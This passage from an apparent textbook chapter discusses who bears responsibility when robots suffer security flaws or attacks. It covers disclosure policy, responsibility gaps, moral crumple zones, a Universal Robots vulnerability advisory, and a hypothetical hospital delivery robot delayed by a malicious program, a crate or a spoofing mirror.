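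An organisation whose software runs on many commercial robots can do more to defend them than a student can. Mayoral-Vilches criticises the policy that Open Robotics introduced in 2020 for handling reports of flaws in ROS 2, because it set no deadline for making the flaws public. He prefers the 90-day limit used by Alias Robotics, a security firm. He also accuses Open Robotics of playing down flaws in the communication software beneath ROS 2 and passing responsibility to the companies that supplied it. This is one side's account, because he helped found Alias Robotics and took part in these disputes.

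It was reasonable to send the reports to the suppliers, who were better placed to repair their own software. But Open Robotics was better placed to warn ROS users, many of whom may not have known which supplier's program their robots used. The party best placed to repair a flaw may therefore not be the best one to warn people about it.

Some philosophers also separate taking responsibility from being at fault. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), which reviews this literature, cites Goetze's proposal for vicarious responsibility, in which people answer for an outcome because they are morally entangled with it. A maintainer whose code contributed to an accident could take responsibility by helping investigators and publishing a correction, without accepting blame.

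### When nobody seems responsible

Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that steers itself and learns as it drives. It stores pictures of the ground with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses them to choose its route. The vehicle falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that caused this. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle relied on data it had collected after landing.

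Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be justly held responsible for what it does. In his view, society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

The responsibility gap doesn't arise in this form for a robot that plans with A*, because its route is predictable from the costmap, goal and settings. A robot steered by a neural network comes closer to Matthias's example, because its developers often can't predict how it will respond to a new image, let alone one designed by an attacker.

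Even then, the responsibility gap concerns one decision by the machine. People decided where the robot would work, how fast it could go and whether it had an independent emergency stop. They don't need to predict a particular wrong turn to know that wrong turns will happen. In a footnote, Matthias allows that a maker might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly advertising its dangers. He treats this as a separate point, but it matters more than the gap for defence against attacks.

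Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps. In a culpability gap, no one deserves blame for a harm. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can't explain to those affected what happened and why, and in a public accountability gap, officials can't explain it to citizens. In an active responsibility gap, people don't know what they should do to prevent harm, or lack the means or motivation to do it.

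Better records can narrow some of these gaps. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified records that investigators could use to trace how several autonomous systems caused a bad outcome, mainly to address culpability and public accountability. For a robot, such records would have to include the raw sensor data. They would do little about active responsibility, because they don't establish who should act before an attack.

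The opposite danger is that the blame falls on whoever happened to be closest. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its makers, at the expense of a human who had little control.

Her main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. Staff had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps. Managers had also kept the plant running despite knowing for weeks that a pipe kept clogging. Newspapers nevertheless reported the accident mainly as human error. Elish argues that this public story left out the people who had designed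 the control room and managed the plant, though she doesn't claim that the staff made no mistakes.

She sees the same risk in a 2018 case in Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a woman pushing her bicycle. The safety driver faced possible criminal charges and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable.

Suppose a remote assistant looks after 20 delivery robots, and a mirror has shifted one robot's estimated position. Her screen shows only that estimate on a map. When prompted to let the robot continue, she clicks "yes", and it runs into a trolley. The company's log will show that a human approved the movement, so she could easily be blamed, although nothing on the screen could have warned her. Investigators should first check whether she had the information to notice the problem, the time to think about it and the authority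 to stop the robot. If she had all of these and ignored a clear alarm, some blame is fair.

### How one maker divides the work

Universal Robots, a Danish company that makes robot arms for factories, shared out these tasks in its security advisory *CVE-2026-8153*, dated 11 May 2026. Its arms don't navigate on their own, but makers of mobile robots face the same choices when someone finds a flaw in their software.

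The flaw was in PolyScope 5, the software that controls the arms. Its Dashboard Server, a network service, passed outside text to the operating system without properly removing characters that have a special meaning there. Anyone who could reach the service over the network could run commands on the robot's computer without logging in. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Attackers can use it only if the Dashboard Server is switched on, and no one had reported such an attack when the advisory appeared.

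Universal Robots fixed the flaw in version 5.25.1 and asked customers to install the update as soon as possible. It told those who couldn't do so immediately to put the robot behind a firewall, keep it separate from the business network, switch off the Dashboard Server if they didn't need it, or accept connections only from trusted computers. The company also reminded customers that "security of your network is essential to security of your robot."

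Vera Mens, a researcher at the security firm Claroty, found and reported the flaw. The US agency CISA helped coordinate the disclosure and recommended in *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026) that users limit the robots' exposure to networks.

Much of this division makes sense, because only the maker can correct the software for everyone and only the customer knows when it can safely interrupt production to install an update. The reminder about networks is also correct. Universal Robots adds that its robots aren't designed for direct access from the internet and that company firewalls typically prevent it, but this is only partly reassuring. Mens told SecurityWeek in *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* that the networks these robots use are often "flat", meaning that they have no internal barriers. An attacker who gets into one computer may then reach a whole fleet of arms.

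The maker is responsible for the first layer of protection, and a careful customer adds a second. One fix to PolyScope protects every customer who installs it, whereas each factory has to rebuild its own network. Small factories may not employ anyone who can do that, so an integrator that installs the robot should set up the network or say clearly that it hasn't.

The company's handling of the flaw compares well with what critics described a few years earlier. *Industrial robot ransomware* (2019) accused several makers of robot arms of leaving security flaws "up to the end user". Mayoral-Vilches found flaws in Universal Robots' products that had gone unrepaired for more than a year. ABB took more than four years on average to repair flaws, although its quickest repair took 14 days. One advisory isn't enough to show that makers in general have improved.

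*Robot Hacking Manual (RHM)* (2022) raises two questions that the advisory helps to answer. If attackers hurt someone through a flaw that the maker knew about but hadn't repaired, who is responsible? And who is responsible if the maker had repaired it but the customer hadn't installed the update? In the first case, the maker had control and knowledge, so it bears most of the responsibility, unless it warned customers and they ignored a simple precaution. In the second case, responsibility moves towards the customer, but only if the maker told them about the update and they had a fair chance to install it. Winkelman and colleagues likewise expect that car owners who reject an important security update may be liable.

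### One delay in a tunnel, with three causes

Suppose a delivery robot carries blood samples through a service tunnel between two hospital buildings. An integrator built the robot with Nav2, a courier company operates it, and the hospital owns the tunnel. A longer route leads through the wards. One morning the robot arrives so late that the laboratory has to throw a sample away.

In the first version, a malicious program has put a false obstacle in the robot's costmap. In the test tunnel of Szvoren and colleagues, this lengthened the trip by 86%. The same increase on a ten-minute trip would make the robot more than eight minutes late.

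The integrator could have prevented this, though the right method depends on where the malicious code runs. In the London simulation it was a separate ROS node, and access rules could stop such a program from writing to the costmap. On the real robot it ran as part of the global planner, which needs the costmap. Access rules wouldn't help there, so the integrator would have to inspect outside software before installing it and check regularly that nobody has changed the files. This work would mainly take engineering time, most of it once per robot model, with further checks at each update. If the courier added unapproved software itself, the courier takes on much of the responsibility.

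In the second version, someone has left a real crate in the tunnel, which is the easiest cause to foresee. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes a contest for robots that explore tunnels and caves, in which a moving obstacle blocked the path of one of the winning team's walking robots, and the robot stayed stuck for the rest of the round.

The hospital can prevent most such delays by keeping the tunnel clear, which it may already do for fire safety. Clearing it takes a porter a few minutes. The courier can arrange for someone to answer when a robot reports it is stuck, and can send urgent samples early or with a person. The integrator should make sure the robot reports the blockage quickly and tries the other route.

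A manufacturer could build a robot that clears its own way. *SwipeBot* (2023) presents a research robot that classifies obstacles as fixed or movable and tries to clear the movable ones. This would help with a light box but not with a heavy crate, and a robot that pushes objects around a hospital creates new dangers. Whether a thief or a tired cleaner left the crate matters greatly for deciding who is to blame, but it hardly changes how to prevent the problem.

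In the third version, an attacker has hidden a large moving mirror in a recess in the tunnel wall. The robot's position estimate drifts, so it misses its exit and has to stop and work out where it is. This assumes the mirror works against a robot with a stored map, which is uncertain.

The sensor maker can do little, since the mirror returns the LiDAR's own light. The integrator could check the LiDAR's estimate against measurements from the wheels, but this would take engineering time and cause some false alarms. It could also put a few markers on the tunnel walls for a camera to read, which would require the camera, some software and the hospital's permission. The hospital could remove the mirror if someone noticed it, or fit a lock, which would keep out strangers and some of the people who leave crates. A public authority could pay for tests of these defences, which no single integrator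 has reason to fund.

The table shows how the four grounds apply to each version, and its entries are judgements. An attacker who can be found should pay in every case.

| | Malicious program | Real crate | Moving mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Integrator, or courier if it added the program | Hospital | Integrator over the software, hospital over the tunnel |
| Foreseeability | High: researchers have demonstrated it | Very high: it happens without attackers | Low until March 2026, when researchers published the attack; moderate since |
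| Lowest cost | Integrator | Hospital | Uncertain without tests |
| Benefit | Integrator, courier and hospital | Courier and hospital, integrator less directly | Integrator, courier and hospital |
| Duty to prevent | Mainly integrator | Hospital keeps the tunnel clear; courier responds | Integrator tests wrong positions and limits the harm; hospital controls access |
| Who should pay first | Integrator | Courier, with a claim on the hospital if it broke an agreement | Courier's insurer, if everyone took reasonable care |

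The grounds for assigning responsibility align most closely for the malicious program, where the integrator has the control, the knowledge and the cheapest remedy. For the crate, they support dividing the duty between two organisations, which can settle the details in a contract. For the mirror, they mostly support a duty to find out more and to limit the harm when a robot gets its position wrong.

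Some losses will remain after everyone has done what they reasonably can. Matthias gives the example of a technician who loses a simpler Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of his own. Society shares such losses through insurance and taxes. That works for a spoiled blood sample, but an attack on thousands of vehicles at once might exceed what insurers can pay. Winkelman and colleagues suggest that governments consider backing the insurers in such a case, as the United States did for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001.
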